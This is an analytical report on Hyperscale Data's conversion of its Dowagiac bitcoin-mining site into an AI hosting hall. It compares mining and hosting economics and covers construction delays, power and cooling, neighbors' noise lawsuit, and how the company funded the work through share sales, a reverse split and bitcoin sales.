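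Hashprice was close to $40 when Hyperscale Data switched off its machines, but much lower when the company signed the contract. Harper, Dorey and colleagues (2026) report in *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series — June 2026* that the June average of $30.37 was the lowest for any month up to then. Their employer, Luxor, runs a mining pool and sells contracts that let miners fix their hashprice in advance. Harper, Dorey and colleagues (2026) report in *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series — August 2026* that hashprice rose from $31.63 to $39.33 during August.

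The recovery didn't last. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Revenue Per EH/s Falls 14.2% to $33,095 a Day* (2026) puts revenue at the equivalent of $33.10 per PH/s a day for the week to 2 November. Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*, reports a record-low daily figure of $25.93 on 29 November, then $19.04 on 6 December.

| 2026 | Hashprice (per PH/s a day) | Yearly revenue per MW | Left after electricity |
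|---|---|---|---|
| June average | $30.37 | $554,000 | $116,000 |
| July average | $31.21 | $570,000 | $132,000 |
| August average | $34.63 | $632,000 | $194,000 |
| 31 August | $39.33 | $718,000 | $280,000 |
| Week to 2 November | $33.10 | $604,000 | $166,000 |
| 29 November | $25.93 | $473,000 | $35,000 |
| 6 December | $19.04 | $347,000 | −$91,000 |

*The last two columns assume 20 J/TH machines that run all year at that hashprice, with electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.*

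These machines need a hashprice of $24 to cover electricity at 5 cents. Belov expects the next adjustment to cut mining difficulty by about 6.6%, which would raise the 6 December hashprice only to about $20.40.

Mining profit depends as much on the power price as on the hashprice. Harper and colleagues estimate an industry average of 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the Dowagiac site may well have paid more. At 7 cents, the illustrative price used earlier for the AI customer's electricity, the breakeven hashprice is $33.60. At that price, the site would have lost money in June and July and barely covered its electricity bill in August.

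Newer machines do better. Belov compares two Bitmain models at the 6 December hashprice and an electricity price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The S21 XP, which uses 13.5 J/TH, earns $5.14 a day and uses $4.37 of electricity. The older S19K Pro, which uses 23 J/TH, earns $2.28 and uses $3.31. A megawatt of S21 XPs would therefore earn about $77,000 a year after electricity, before repairs and the price of the machines.

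Electricity is only part of a mining company's costs. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) puts the median total cost at large listed miners, including overhead and financing, at about $44 per PH/s a day in the third quarter of 2025. Costs may have fallen since then, but hashprice stayed below $44 throughout the summer and autumn of 2026. A typical miner could cover its electricity bill for most of that time and still lose money.

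### Mining and the AI contract compared

If 28 MW of Dowagiac's 30 MW powered mining machines that used 20 J/TH, the site had a hashrate of 1,400 PH/s. At a hashprice of $40 per PH/s per day, it would earn $20.4 million a year, about a third of the AI contract's $60 million a year. At the 29 November hashprice, it would earn $13.3 million a year.

The contract brings in about $2.3 million for each megawatt the site draws, based on $60 million in revenue and a total supply of up to 26 MW. That is roughly three times the mining revenue per megawatt at a hashprice of $40, and almost five times the revenue at the 29 November hashprice. Dividing by 20 MW instead would exaggerate the difference, because that figure excludes cooling and losses.

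Construction costs narrow the gap further. The mining hall already existed, while the AI hall needs building work, for which the company budgeted about $120 million in June. Recovering that over ten years with a 10% return takes about $19.5 million a year. The comparison also depends on who pays for electricity. The table below assumes Hyperscale Data pays for it out of the $60 million, which is the less favorable case for AI hosting.

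| Per year | Mining at $40 | Mining at $25.93 | AI hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20.4 million | $13.3 million | $60.0 million |
| Electricity at 5 cents | $12.3 million | $12.3 million | $11.4 million |
| Construction | none | none | $19.5 million |
| Left over | $8.2 million | $1.0 million | $29.1 million |

*Illustrative calculations. They leave out staff, repairs, taxes and the replacement of mining machines, and they assume the full 20 MW at a flat price.*

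Hashprice would have to reach about $81 for mining to leave as much money after costs as AI hosting does at this site. Its highest monthly average in 2025 was $59.38, according to Harper and colleagues. At the network's size in late November, a hashprice of $81 would require a bitcoin price of around $186,000, about 50% above the October 2025 peak.

However, the advantage of AI hosting depends on the price and the building costs. At the Texas lease's rate, the same 20 MW would bring in about $33 million a year and leave only about $2 million after electricity and construction, less than mining would leave at $40. If the work cost $14 million per megawatt, the top of Cleary Gottlieb's range for new data centers, recovering it would take about $46 million a year and nearly eliminate the surplus at the Michigan contract's rate. Hyperscale Data (2026) announced on 17 September that it had invested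 more than $70 million in the Michigan facility and the subsidiary that runs it, but that total may include spending from before the AI contract.

### Why the gap is so large

Miners worldwide compete for the same bitcoin, and the network pays the same for a hash from Michigan as for one from Texas. Whenever hashprice rises, owners switch idle machines back on, which raises the difficulty. Harper and colleagues estimated that about a fifth of the world's mining capacity was idle in August. Machines using 25 to 38 J/TH earned about $45 per megawatt-hour that month, slightly less than the average power cost of $48. So the least efficient miners still operating make almost nothing, and more efficient ones earn little beyond the value of the electricity they save.

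An AI customer has fewer sites to choose from, because large power connections are scarce. It also loses more by waiting, because its GPUs and servers lose value whether or not they are running. By Cleary Gottlieb's figures, that hardware costs very roughly $13 million to $17 million per megawatt. Compared with that, $3 million a year for hosting is affordable, as long as the customer can rent out the hardware.

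There is also far more money in AI. At the end of November, the world's bitcoin miners were together earning just under $10 billion a year. Anthropic's August agreement with Nscale alone is worth $45 billion.

### What the shutdown cost in lost mining revenue

Hashprice averaged about $35 from September to November, judging by the readings above. At that rate, the site's capacity of 1,400 PH/s would have earned about $4.5 million over those 91 days. Electricity would have cost $3.1 million, so a rough estimate of the profit Hyperscale Data gave up, before other costs, is $1.4 million.

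With older machines at 30 J/TH, revenue would have been about $3 million, slightly less than the electricity bill. In that case the company lost nothing by switching them off.

When the company made the decision, it could have expected a little more. On 31 August, traders were pricing in an average hashprice of $37.59 for the next six months, according to Luxor's data service, Hashrate Index (2026). At that price, revenue would have been about $4.8 million over the same 91 days.

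The gap continues until the first AI space is ready, which the company was aiming for in December. At the 6 December hashprice, a full December without mining would add about $800,000 to the lost revenue but nothing to the lost profit, because the machines would have cost more to run than they earned.

These figures also overstate the cost of stopping all at once. Under the June plan, the first phase would have taken about 13 MW starting on 21 September, and much of the mining would have ended within three weeks anyway.

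The first 10 MW of AI hosting should bring in $2.5 million a month at the flat price, or about $2 million after electricity. If removing the miners lets that phase start three weeks earlier, the extra fees make up for the whole $1.4 million. Each month of construction delay costs the company about $2 million, which is more than it lost from three months without mining.

### The case for continuing to mine

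Mining is easy to start because the machines can run in a cheap building and the owner doesn't have to find a customer first. The network pays in bitcoin, which the miner can sell the same day, so mining income doesn't depend on a single customer. Income from the AI contract does, and it could stop if that customer went bankrupt.

A miner can also switch off when electricity is expensive. At a hashprice of $40, a 20 J/TH machine earns about $83 per megawatt-hour, so it makes sense to stop when power costs more than that. Some grids also pay large users to cut back. In August 2023, the mining company Riot received $31.7 million in power credits in Texas, worth about 1,136 bitcoin at that month's average price, according to Finance Magnates' *Riot Pivots to Electricity and HIVE to AI* (2023). Texas miners also switch off on hot summer afternoons to reduce their transmission charges. Dowagiac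 is on a different grid, and a miner there might earn much less this way. Still, an AI customer paying for continuous power would be unlikely to accept such interruptions.

The biggest attraction of mining is the chance to profit from a rise in bitcoin's price, which a hosting fee doesn't give the site owner. In August 2026 the price rose 24.5%, from $62,889 to $78,312, and hashprice rose by almost the same percentage. Electricity costs didn't change, so the yearly surplus per megawatt in the 20 J/TH example doubled, from about $139,000 to $280,000.

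But other miners soon compete such gains away. Bitcoin's price was almost the same on 1 November as on 31 August, at $78,248, but hashprice had fallen by about 16% because difficulty had risen by 18%. Harper and colleagues had warned of this in their August review, because many Texas miners switch their machines back on after the summer and difficulty had risen every October since 2022. Bitcoin's price then fell by about a quarter in November.

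A company that expects bitcoin to rise can also hold some without running machines or worrying about mining difficulty. Hyperscale Data instead sold bitcoin to pay for construction. The 685 coins whose sale The Block reported on 14 August would have been worth about $10 million more at the end of that month.

Mining makes most sense where electricity is cheap and no AI customer wants the site, which may be true of the 10 MW in Montana. Even there, at the 6 December hashprice, 20 J/TH machines cover their electricity only if it costs less than about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

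## What has to be built at the Michigan site, and is it on schedule?

Hyperscale Data has to turn part of an old factory that was until recently full of bitcoin machines into a data center with better cooling, power protection and networking. The work is behind schedule. The company planned to hand over the first 10 MW by 21 September 2026, but in November it was aiming for December. By early December it does not appear to have announced that any of the neocloud's 20 MW was in service.

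The site may already host a little AI computing for the earlier cloud customer. That customer could add five racks (the cabinets that hold the computers) to its first seven, according to Data Center Dynamics, but all twelve would use only about 0.5 MW.

### The factory and its land

The existing data center takes up only about 100,000 of the building's 617,000 square feet, according to Baxtel.

Oladimeji and others date the purchase to May 2022, but that seems to be when the group took full control of the subsidiary that already owned the site. Data Center Map's *Hyperscale Data Michigan* records that the subsidiary, Alliance Cloud Services, bought the site in December 2020 for $3.9 million, or about $6 per square foot. In May 2022 the group, then called BitNile, bought the remaining 30% of Alliance Cloud Services.

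Hyperscale Data (2026) announced on 26 June that it had completed the March deal for neighboring land. The land is forest, which executive chairman Milton "Todd" Ault III called a "natural, long-term buffer" between the site and its surroundings, according to DBusiness' *Hyperscale Data’s Michigan AI Data Center Doubles its Land Holdings*.

The company also wants to assemble, test and train robots in the factory. In May, after signing an agreement with the robot developer AGIBOT, it set aside more than 100,000 square feet for AI and robotics together. That is plenty of room for both. At 40 kilowatts per rack, 20 MW would power 500 racks, which would cover 25,000 square feet, assuming 50 square feet per rack including aisles. Electricity is much scarcer. If the neocloud's computers and their cooling take 26 MW, about 4 MW of the present supply remains for the robots, the earlier customer and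 everything else in the building.

### Converting a mining hall

A mining hall already has the transformers that lower the grid's high voltage to the few hundred volts that computers use. It needs little else between the transformers and the machines. If the power fails, a miner loses only the bitcoin it would have earned during the outage.

An AI customer loses more in a power cut than a bitcoin miner does. Thousands of GPUs may be training one model together, and a power cut destroys all the work since the last saved copy. A neocloud may also have promised its own customers near-constant service.

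Most data centers therefore have batteries that take over instantly and diesel generators that start within seconds. Backing up a 26 MW load would take eleven 2.5 MW generators, plus at least one spare. Many data centers also run two electrical paths to each rack, each able to carry the full load, so the computers keep running while technicians repair one of them. The second path adds a lot of equipment but hardly changes how much power the site uses.

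Hyperscale Data has not said how much backup power it is building. In June, it said its construction fund would pay for work including electrical distribution, cooling and networking. It didn't mention batteries or generators, though they could come under "other capital expenditures".

The GPUs need different cooling from the mining machines. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the old hall already got rid of about as much heat as the new one will. But a mining machine gives off only about 3.5 kilowatts and tolerates warm, dusty air, so fans can cool it by blowing outside air through the building. A GPU rack gives off far more heat in a small space and needs cleaner air at a steadier temperature.

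The airflow that a rack needs is:

airflow = heat ÷ (heat capacity of air × temperature rise)

A cubic meter of air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules for each degree Celsius it warms. If the air warms by 15 degrees as it passes through a 40-kilowatt rack, the rack needs 40 ÷ (1.2 × 15), or about 2.2 cubic meters of air a second. Strong fans and closed-off aisles can supply that. Some recent GPU racks draw 130 kilowatts or more and would need over 7 cubic meters a second.

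Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air. About 3 liters of water a second, warming by 10 degrees, can carry away 130 kilowatts. Builders of the densest halls therefore run liquid through metal plates on the chips, then through heat exchangers to outdoor coolers. Hyperscale Data has not said which GPUs the neocloud will install or how it will cool them. The cooling choice affects the budget because a hall with only air cooling would need new pipes, pumps and outdoor coolers before it could hold the densest racks.

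The network also needs rebuilding. Mining machines exchange little data with the outside world and almost none with each other. GPUs that share a task exchange huge amounts, so they need fast fiber links inside the hall. Most customers also want at least two separate fiber routes out of the building. Security has to improve too, since 20 MW of GPUs and servers may be worth around $300 million.

Finally, engineers test everything together. They usually connect large electric heaters in place of the computers, run them at full load and cut the power to see whether the batteries, generators and cooling respond. A hall can therefore have electricity weeks before it is ready for a customer.

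### Why 28 MW of supply yields about 20 MW for computers

The Michigan site used about 28 MW in 2025, according to TipRanks' *Hyperscale Data to add capacity at Michigan Data Center for AI solutions*. The AI contract covers 20 MW of critical capacity, and most of the difference goes to cooling and electrical losses.

Engineers measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. A mining hall that needs only fans might have a PUE of about 1.05, so nearly 27 of the 28 MW would reach the machines. The company's estimate for the 52 MW implies a PUE of up to 1.3 for AI hosting.

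| Use of the 28 MW | Power |
|---|---|
| The customer's computers | 20.0 MW |
| Cooling | 4.0 MW |
| Losses in transformers, batteries and cables | 1.4 MW |
| Lighting, offices and other equipment | 0.6 MW |
| Spare | 2.0 MW |

*An illustrative split that assumes a PUE of 1.3.*

The spare 2 MW matters because the site's PUE may rise above 1.3 on the hottest days, when cooling takes the most power. With 28 MW, the site can supply the computers' full 20 MW as long as its PUE stays at or below 1.4. At 1.5, the computers could draw only 18.7 MW, unless the company used the full 30 MW that Oladimeji and Data Center Dynamics give as the site's capacity. The company therefore has little margin for error in the cooling design and not enough power for a second large customer.

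### Is the budget realistic?

In June, Hyperscale Data set a target of about $120 million for its Michigan construction fund. After the second quarter, management expected to need more than $100 million for the data center's expansion, according to Quartr. For 20 MW, those figures come to $5 million to $6 million per megawatt. Cleary Gottlieb puts the cost of an AI data center without computers at $8 million to $14 million per megawatt, or $160 million to $280 million for 20 MW.

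The company already has a building and a power connection, which explains part of the gap. Suppose a new 100,000-square-foot building cost $250 per square foot, or $25 million, and a new connection and substation cost $15 million. Owning both would save $40 million, or $2 million per megawatt, and lower the cost at the bottom of the range from $8 million to $6 million per megawatt. On these rough figures, the budget is possible if everything else comes in at the low end. At the middle of the range, $11 million per megawatt, the project would still cost $180 million after the same saving.

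The customer's one-time fit-out payments may also cover some of the work, and each $20 million it pays would lower the company's own cost by $1 million per megawatt. The design may include less backup power than most data centers have. Some AI customers accept that, particularly for training, because an interrupted run can restart from a saved copy.

Earlier spending could also explain some of the gap. TipRanks reports that the company had already started construction on the AI part of the building in 2025 and was ordering equipment. If the neocloud can use any of that construction or equipment, the new budget doesn't have to cover it. But the earlier AI customer ordered less than a third of a megawatt, so the equipment may have been for a much smaller hall.

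The budget may also be too low. In November, CoinLab reported that the company still had to spend $74.8 million on the data center. If the budget was still $120 million, it had spent about $45 million. Yet on 17 September the company had already put its investment in the facility and Alliance Cloud Services at more than $70 million.

The figures are consistent if at least $25 million of the $70 million went on things outside the June budget, such as buying the building and equipping it for mining. Otherwise the budget has grown. The two figures add up to about $145 million, or $7.2 million per megawatt, which is close to the bottom of Cleary Gottlieb's range. Older spending seems the more likely explanation, because the group has owned and worked on the site since 2020, but the company's public totals don't show which is right.

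### The schedule has slipped

Under the June timetable, the company had 90 days from signing to deliver the first 10 MW. That was very short, since buyers of large transformers, switchgear and generators have often waited a year or more for delivery in recent years. The company could have met the date only if it already had most of the equipment or could reuse what had powered the miners.

On 2 September, 19 days before the deadline, Hyperscale Data said engineering design and equipment procurement were still in progress. This alone didn't prove a delay, because builders often order equipment for a second phase while they finish the first. But the company had switched off the last miners only on 1 September, and rewiring and testing a hall takes longer than three weeks.

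Hyperscale Data promised investors monthly reports, starting in July, on the balance of the construction fund, the money spent from it that month, and progress on the building work. The $70 million in the 17 September update was a much broader total and is a poor guide to how much of the first phase was ready four days before the deadline.

In early November, Basis Desk's *Hyperscale Data Holds $50.6M in Bitcoin and Cash* (2026) reported a December target. That is ten to fourteen weeks later than planned and roughly doubles the original 90-day schedule.

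Even if the hall starts up in December, fees might not begin that month. The target is to energize the hall, or switch on its electricity, and testing may follow before the handover that starts the fees.

A delay into January would cost the company less than the delay so far, because the contract's end date would then move back too. The company would receive the same fees later, but it would still have to pay its other bills while it waited.

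The second phase was due on 20 December, 180 days after signing, but the December target covers only the first 10 MW. If the company keeps the original 90-day gap between phases, the second would start in March 2027. Because both phases end together, starting the second three months after the first would cost the company about $7.5 million in fees at the flat price.

The unspent money also suggests that the second phase will be late. If the budget is $120 million and each phase costs half of it, the $45 million already spent would cover three-quarters of the first phase and none of the second. This estimate is rough, because the phases share equipment and suppliers may not ask for full payment until after delivery. Still, the remaining $74.8 million was more than twice the cash the company held on 1 November. At the end of October, the company hired the property firm Newmark to look for long-term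 debt for the site (Hyperscale Data, 2026).

It looks possible to meet the December target for some of the first 10 MW, but not to have 20 MW working by the end of the year.

### The plan for 340 MW

The company hopes to eventually have 340 MW at Dowagiac, more than eleven times the present supply. Under the July 2025 plan described in Inspenet's *Hyperscale Data to complete its 340 MW AI data center campus*, supply would rise from 30 MW to 70 MW within 20 months, or by about March 2027. Another 270 MW would follow by the third quarter of 2029.

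Those 270 MW match the upgrade from 30 MW to 300 MW that Hyperscale Data had discussed with the local utility. The other 40 MW would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from gas generators on the site.

The utility upgrade is uncertain because the company and the utility had only an agreement in principle when the company announced it, and such agreements usually don't oblige either side to build or pay for anything. In its September release, the company still called the 340 MW "ultimately anticipated" and did not mention signing the letter of authorization that would start the 44 months of work.

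The utility would have had to start by about the end of January 2026 to finish by the end of September 2029. If the two sides signed the letter in December 2026, the upgrade would be complete around August 2030. The 2029 date in the headline of DBusiness' *Hyperscale Data Planning Major Expansion of Michigan AI Data Center by 2029* now looks unachievable unless the company signed the letter without announcing it.

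The size of the request helps explain the wait. At 800 homes per megawatt, 300 MW is enough for 240,000 homes, and Dowagiac has fewer than 6,000 residents. For a load that large, a utility may have to check that the rest of its network can handle it, then build high-voltage lines and a substation.

The neocloud's option on a further 32 MW doesn't depend on the full utility upgrade. Together with the first 20 MW, it would need up to 68 MW, just within the 70 MW of the first step. The option expires in June or December 2028, depending on which of the company's descriptions is right, and the full upgrade would finish well after that even if it began today. The extra 40 MW is therefore the more important part of the plan for the next few years, because without it the customer will have no capacity to expand into.

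| Part of the plan | Status |
|---|---|
| About 30 MW of supply | In place |
| 48.5 acres of extra land | Bought |
| 20 MW for the neocloud | Under contract, but not known to be in service |
| 32 MW more for the neocloud | Right of first offer, if the power is available |
| Increase from 30 MW to 300 MW | Agreement in principle with the utility |
| A further 40 MW, for 340 MW in total | Company plan |
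| Customers for the remaining 80% of the power | No large contract yet |

Filling the campus would also cost far more than the current project. At a PUE of 1.3, 340 MW of supply supports about 262 MW of critical capacity, or 242 MW more than the neocloud has ordered. Building the additional 242 MW would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion at Cleary Gottlieb's range of costs, and about $1.5 billion even at the $6 million per megawatt budgeted for the first 20 MW. Hyperscale Data is struggling to find the last $75 million for its first large AI hall, so it would need a partner, a buyer or a customer willing to pay in advance. When it hired Northland Capital Markets, it was considering joint ventures as well as new debt and shares.

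### Noise and local opposition

People who live near the site have complained about noise for years. In July, *Neighbors say noise from Michigan data center is 24/7* (Duffy, 2026) reported that the community had lived with it for "a couple of years". Neighbors across the street described a constant, high-pitched sound that kept them awake and made it hard to enjoy being outdoors, according to WOWO's *Michigan Data Center Noise Complaints Grow* (2026).

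Residents have sued in federal court over noise from the data center. They want the case to go ahead as a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected, according to ABC57's *Dowagiac residents seek class action over noise from hyperscale data center*. An Austrian newspaper covered the lawsuit on 23 June (Tahirovic, 2026, *Klage gegen KI-Rechenzentrum*), the same day that Alliance Cloud Services signed the AI contract. *Residents In Michigan Are Suing A Data Center Over Noise Pollution* (Mogg, 2026) reported on the lawsuit in August.

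These reports describe an "AI data center" or a "hyperscale" one, but nearly all the computers there at the time were mining bitcoin. Air-cooled mining machines have small, fast fans, and a typical machine makes about 75 decibels at a distance of one meter. Equal sources of sound add up according to a simple rule:

increase in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(number of machines)

If 28 MW powered 8,000 such machines, together they would be about 39 decibels louder than one. Sound from a small source falls by about 46 decibels between one meter and 200 meters, so the level at 200 meters would be about 68 decibels, roughly that of a busy street. Walls would block some of the sound, but a hall that cools its machines with outside air needs large openings. The estimate is crude because it treats the hall as a single point, but it makes the complaints plausible.

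The shutdown on 1 September should therefore have removed most of the noise. Cutting the noise might have been one reason to stop all the miners at once, though the company didn't mention the lawsuit when it explained the decision. Residents could still seek compensation for the earlier years, but they would have a weaker case for a court order against noise that has stopped.

The AI hall will make noise too. Its outdoor coolers will have fans, although large, slow fans are much quieter than small, fast ones that move the same amount of air. Generators are loud, and operators test them regularly. The forest the company bought can reduce the noise only for neighbors on that side of the site. A 340 MW campus would have to remove more than ten times as much heat as the present one, so the neighbors have good reason to care about the expansion even if the first 20 MW is quiet.

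Ault has argued that the site will bring jobs to the area, and the company expects to hire more than 500 people in Michigan over three years, including robotics engineers, AI data specialists and operations staff. Most of those jobs would probably depend on the robotics plan, since a 20 MW data center needs few permanent staff.

Data centers have become a political issue elsewhere in Michigan, but that hasn't stopped the largest projects. In *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center*, House (2026) reported on 15 October that a local planning commission had approved Google's site plan for a one-gigawatt facility near Detroit's airport, clearing the last major permitting hurdle. "Hyperscale" here means the giant data centers that serve companies such as Google, and Dowagiac isn't one, despite its owner's name. Google's site would be about three times the size of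 the full Dowagiac plan and fifty times that of the neocloud's first order.

Secrecy has caused much of the anger over data centers in Michigan. *Amid furor over data center secrecy, Michigan developers try a new approach* (House, 2026) describes how officials near Lansing promised "radical transparency" on 27 October about a possible data center on 423 acres, before they had decided to build it. Hyperscale Data still hasn't named its customer. Withholding the name matters less while the company is refitting a hall inside a building that has housed computers for years. To expand, it would probably need approval for new buildings and substations, as well as air permits for any gas generators, and some of its neighbors in the town are already suing it.

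## Who is paying for the construction, and how did investors react?

Most of the money for the Michigan site seems to have come from selling new shares and the company's bitcoin. The customer had paid $10.6 million by the end of June. In the autumn, Hyperscale Data was still looking for a long-term lender.

In November, the company still needed to spend $74.8 million on the data center. At the start of that month, it held $50.6 million in cash and bitcoin, which left it about $24 million short even if the rest of the group needed none of that money.

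### Selling new shares

On 18 June 2026, three days after disclosing the contract talks and five days before signing the contract, Hyperscale Data arranged to sell up to $300 million of new shares. It used an at-the-market (ATM) offering, in which shares are sold gradually on the stock exchange at the current price. A broker, Spartan Capital Securities, makes the sales. The company sets the number of shares, the sales period and the minimum price, and it can cap the number sold in a day. Either the company or the broker can suspend the sales.

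Hyperscale Data's share price rose in June, which made it a good time to sell shares. On 29 June, the company named the ATM offering as the main source of money for its construction fund. It said it had other sources, but none with such a "relatively low cost of capital", and some would have added to its debt.

Issuing new shares saves the company interest, but existing shareholders bear the cost through dilution, which means each old share becomes a smaller part of the company. Suppose a company worth $100 has 100 shares, one investor owns ten of them, and the company needs $50.

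- If it sells 50 new shares at $1, it is worth $150 and has 150 shares. The investor's stake falls from 10% to 6.7%, but the ten shares are still worth $10.
- If it can get only 50 cents a share, it has to sell 100. The company is again worth $150, but now has 200 shares. The investor's stake falls to 5%, and the ten shares are worth $7.50.

New shares reduce an existing holder's percentage of the company, but they cost that holder money only if the company sells them for less than they are worth. Whether the company sold shares too cheaply in the ATM offering depends on the share price, which was falling.

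By August, Hyperscale Data had about 679.9 million Class A shares, which trade on the exchange. That total includes any shares it sold over the summer, but the company did not give a separate figure for those when it reported the total to the securities regulator on 20 August. Convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, can also add new stock. Quartr lists a registration filing that lets noteholders resell up to 43 million shares.

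### The reverse split

On 24 August the company carried out a reverse stock split, merging every five shares into one. Hyperscale Data (2026) announced the ratio on 13 August and said each holder's percentage of the company would stay the same, except for the effect of small cash payments for fractions of a share.

| | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Class A shares (listed) | 679.9 million | 136.0 million |
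| Class B shares (unlisted) | 23.9 million | 4.8 million |
| An investor's 1,000 shares | 1,000 | 200 |
| Price per share, if the old price was 5 cents | $0.05 | $0.25 |

The company's announcement gave no reason for the reverse split. Companies usually do one to stay listed on their exchange. NYSE American can tell a company to combine its shares if they trade at a very low price for a long time, and can delist the company if it refuses.

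The split also left much more room for new shares. Hyperscale Data's *Certificate of Amendment to the Certificate of Incorporation* (2026), filed in April, lets the company issue about 2.5 billion shares, and the split did not reduce that limit. Existing common shares took up about 28% of the limit before the split and about 6% afterwards. The company could issue the rest without first asking shareholders to approve a higher limit, though it may not do so.

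Another rule may soon limit the ATM offering more. A US company whose publicly held shares are worth less than $75 million can generally sell only a third of that value in any twelve months through the short registration form the offering uses. The test applies again each time the company files its annual report. At the September low, all the listed shares were worth about $27 million. If they are still worth that little at the next annual filing in 2027, the company could raise only about $9 million a year this way, regardless of how much of the $300 million remains.

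### Borrowing against the bitcoin, then selling it

To raise money without selling shares or bitcoin, Hyperscale Data had borrowed about $30 million by 2 August through Morpho, a lending system that runs as software on a blockchain, without a bank as intermediary. The company pledged part of its bitcoin as collateral and received stablecoins (digital tokens designed to stay at one dollar) or similar assets. The interest rate was variable, at about 4.9%, or roughly $1.5 million a year on the full amount.

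Such a loan is cheap because the lender can always get at the collateral, which must be worth more than the debt. If the price of bitcoin falls too far, the software lets outsiders repay the debt and take the bitcoin at a discount. For example, if a company borrows $30 million against $50 million of bitcoin, and the debt is limited to 80% of the collateral's value, the loan reaches that limit when the bitcoin falls 25%, to $37.5 million, which is about as far as bitcoin fell in November alone.

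Hyperscale Data said the loan would let it keep long-term ownership of the pledged coins, but it was already selling bitcoin. It had sold 685 coins by 14 August, and The Block reported on 2 September that it had sold 830 coins for roughly $53 million over five weeks. The Block also cited the tracking site Bitcoin Treasuries, which counted 275 coins left, worth $21.2 million.

Most of the published numbers are consistent, though they appear to conflict. The 830 coins sold must include the earlier 685. The other 145 sold for about $10 million, or some $69,000 each, which matches the rise in bitcoin's price during August. Adding the 275 remaining coins to the 830 gives a starting total of about 1,105.

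| 2026 | Sold since late July | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | none | about 1,105 |
| 14 August | 685 | about 420 |
| 2 September | 830 | 275 |
| Before the final sale | about 893 | about 212 |
| 8 November | all | none |

*The late July and 14 August balances, and the 893, are calculated from the other figures. They leave out newly mined coins.*

The company reportedly held about 1,006 coins on 30 July, but that can't be the starting total, because selling 830 of them would have left only 176, fewer than the 212 in the final sale. The company may have already sold about 100 coins by that day, or the figure may be an error for 1,106. Mining doesn't explain the difference, because at the network's size in late November, the Michigan and Montana machines together would have produced only about 30 coins in five weeks. Some reports also say 215 coins were left, which is close to the 212 in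 the final sale and probably describes a later date than the 275.

Adding the $30 million loan to the $53 million from the sales would overstate what the company raised, because some of the sale proceeds probably went to repay the loan. By 2 September the company's remaining bitcoin was worth $21.2 million, less than the $30 million it had borrowed a month earlier. Unless it had pledged other collateral, it must have repaid at least $9 million by then, and probably much more, since the collateral has to exceed the debt.

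At the price on 1 November, the last 212 coins would have been worth about $16.6 million. That would leave about $34 million of the company's $50.6 million in cash. The final sale turned the bitcoin into cash without increasing the total, and left the company with no bitcoin to pledge for another Morpho loan.

### The search for a long-term loan

On 28 October, Hyperscale Data announced that it had hired Newmark to arrange "non-dilutive" long-term debt for the site, meaning a loan that doesn't involve issuing new shares. In June, the company had counted avoiding debt as an advantage of its at-the-market (ATM) share offering. The change suggests that share sales had not raised enough, or that the share price had become too low to continue them.

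The company does not seem to have closed a loan by mid-November, when it was still short of money for the project and warned about its ability to stay in business. It is unclear whether it has closed one since. Hiring an arranger does not commit any lender to make a loan, and lenders can spend months examining a building, its contract and its tenant.

On paper, the contract could support a loan. Borrowing the outstanding $74.8 million for ten years at an illustrative 10% would require equal annual payments of about $12.2 million. The first 10 MW alone should bring in $30 million a year at the flat price, or about $24 million after paying for electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is about twice the annual loan payment, before staff and other costs.

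A loan would also be much cheaper for existing shareholders than selling new shares at the September low of $0.1984. At that price, the company would have to sell about 377 million shares to raise $74.8 million, nearly three times as many as it had after the reverse split.

| | New shares at $0.1984 | Ten-year loan at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| New shares issued | 377 million | none |
| Existing holders' stake afterwards | 26.5% | 100% |
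| Yearly loan payment | none | $12.2 million |
| Existing holders' part of the yearly surplus | $12.9 million | $36.4 million |

*Illustrative calculations for the full 20 MW in the first ten years. The surplus is $60 million in fees less $11.4 million for electricity and any loan payment. Other costs are left out, and the share sales are assumed not to lower the price.*

With these assumptions, selling shares would cost less than the loan only at a price above about $1.64, eight times the September low. The company's claim in June that the ATM offering was its cheapest source of funding may have been reasonable at the June price, if management thought the shares were fully valued, but it is hard to defend at 20 cents.

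The one real advantage of selling shares is that the company never has to repay the money. If the customer left or construction failed, a lender could take the site, while new shareholders would lose money along with the old ones. A lender will therefore care that the customer is anonymous, its deposit is small and the hall is unfinished. The lender might ask for a guarantee from the customer's backers, or hold back the money until the first phase is working, in which case the loan wouldn't help finish that phase.

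### What the accounts show

Hyperscale Data was losing money before it signed the AI contract, and it relied on investors to cover the losses. According to edgar.tools, its accumulated deficit (past losses minus past profits) grew from $629 million at the end of 2024 to $735 million at the end of 2025. Over the same year, the total that shareholders had paid for their shares above nominal value rose by $184 million. The company's liabilities totaled $188 million.

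Hyperscale Data had a net loss of $54.1 million in the first half of 2026, about twice its loss a year earlier, according to Quartr. Much of the loss was non-cash, including a fall in the value of its digital assets. The company's cash shortage came mainly from investments, which can include both construction and purchases of assets. These used $45.1 million, compared with $9.9 million for everyday operations. Financing brought in $70.8 million.

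In August, management considered the company's cash and other liquid assets insufficient for the next twelve months. The November accounts included a formal warning of "substantial doubt" about the company's ability to continue as a going concern. US accounting rules require management to consider whether the company can pay its debts as they fall due during the year after it issues the accounts. A warning tends to make lenders more cautious, but it doesn't mean that bankruptcy is certain or even likely, and many companies with one go on to raise the money they need. This one came about three weeks after the company began looking for a loan.

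Hyperscale Data's revenue rose by about 29% between the second and third quarters of 2026, from $34.8 million to about $45 million. In a headline on 16 November, Hyperscale Data (2026) described third-quarter revenue as up 84% "quarter over quarter", which normally means compared with the previous three months. The 84% is the increase since the third quarter of 2025, when revenue was $24.3 million according to MarketBeat's *Hyperscale Data Q3 2025 Earnings Report* (2025).

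Little of this revenue comes from data centers. The clearest breakdown, which Hyperscale Data (2026) published on 30 April, covers the first quarter of 2026.

| Source of first-quarter revenue | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Crane operations | $11 million | 25% |
| Gresham Worldwide, a defense business | $10 million | 23% |
| Legal settlement received by Ault Lending | $10 million | 23% |
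| Bitcoin and other crypto mining | $5 million | 11% |
| Hotels and real estate | $4 million | 9% |
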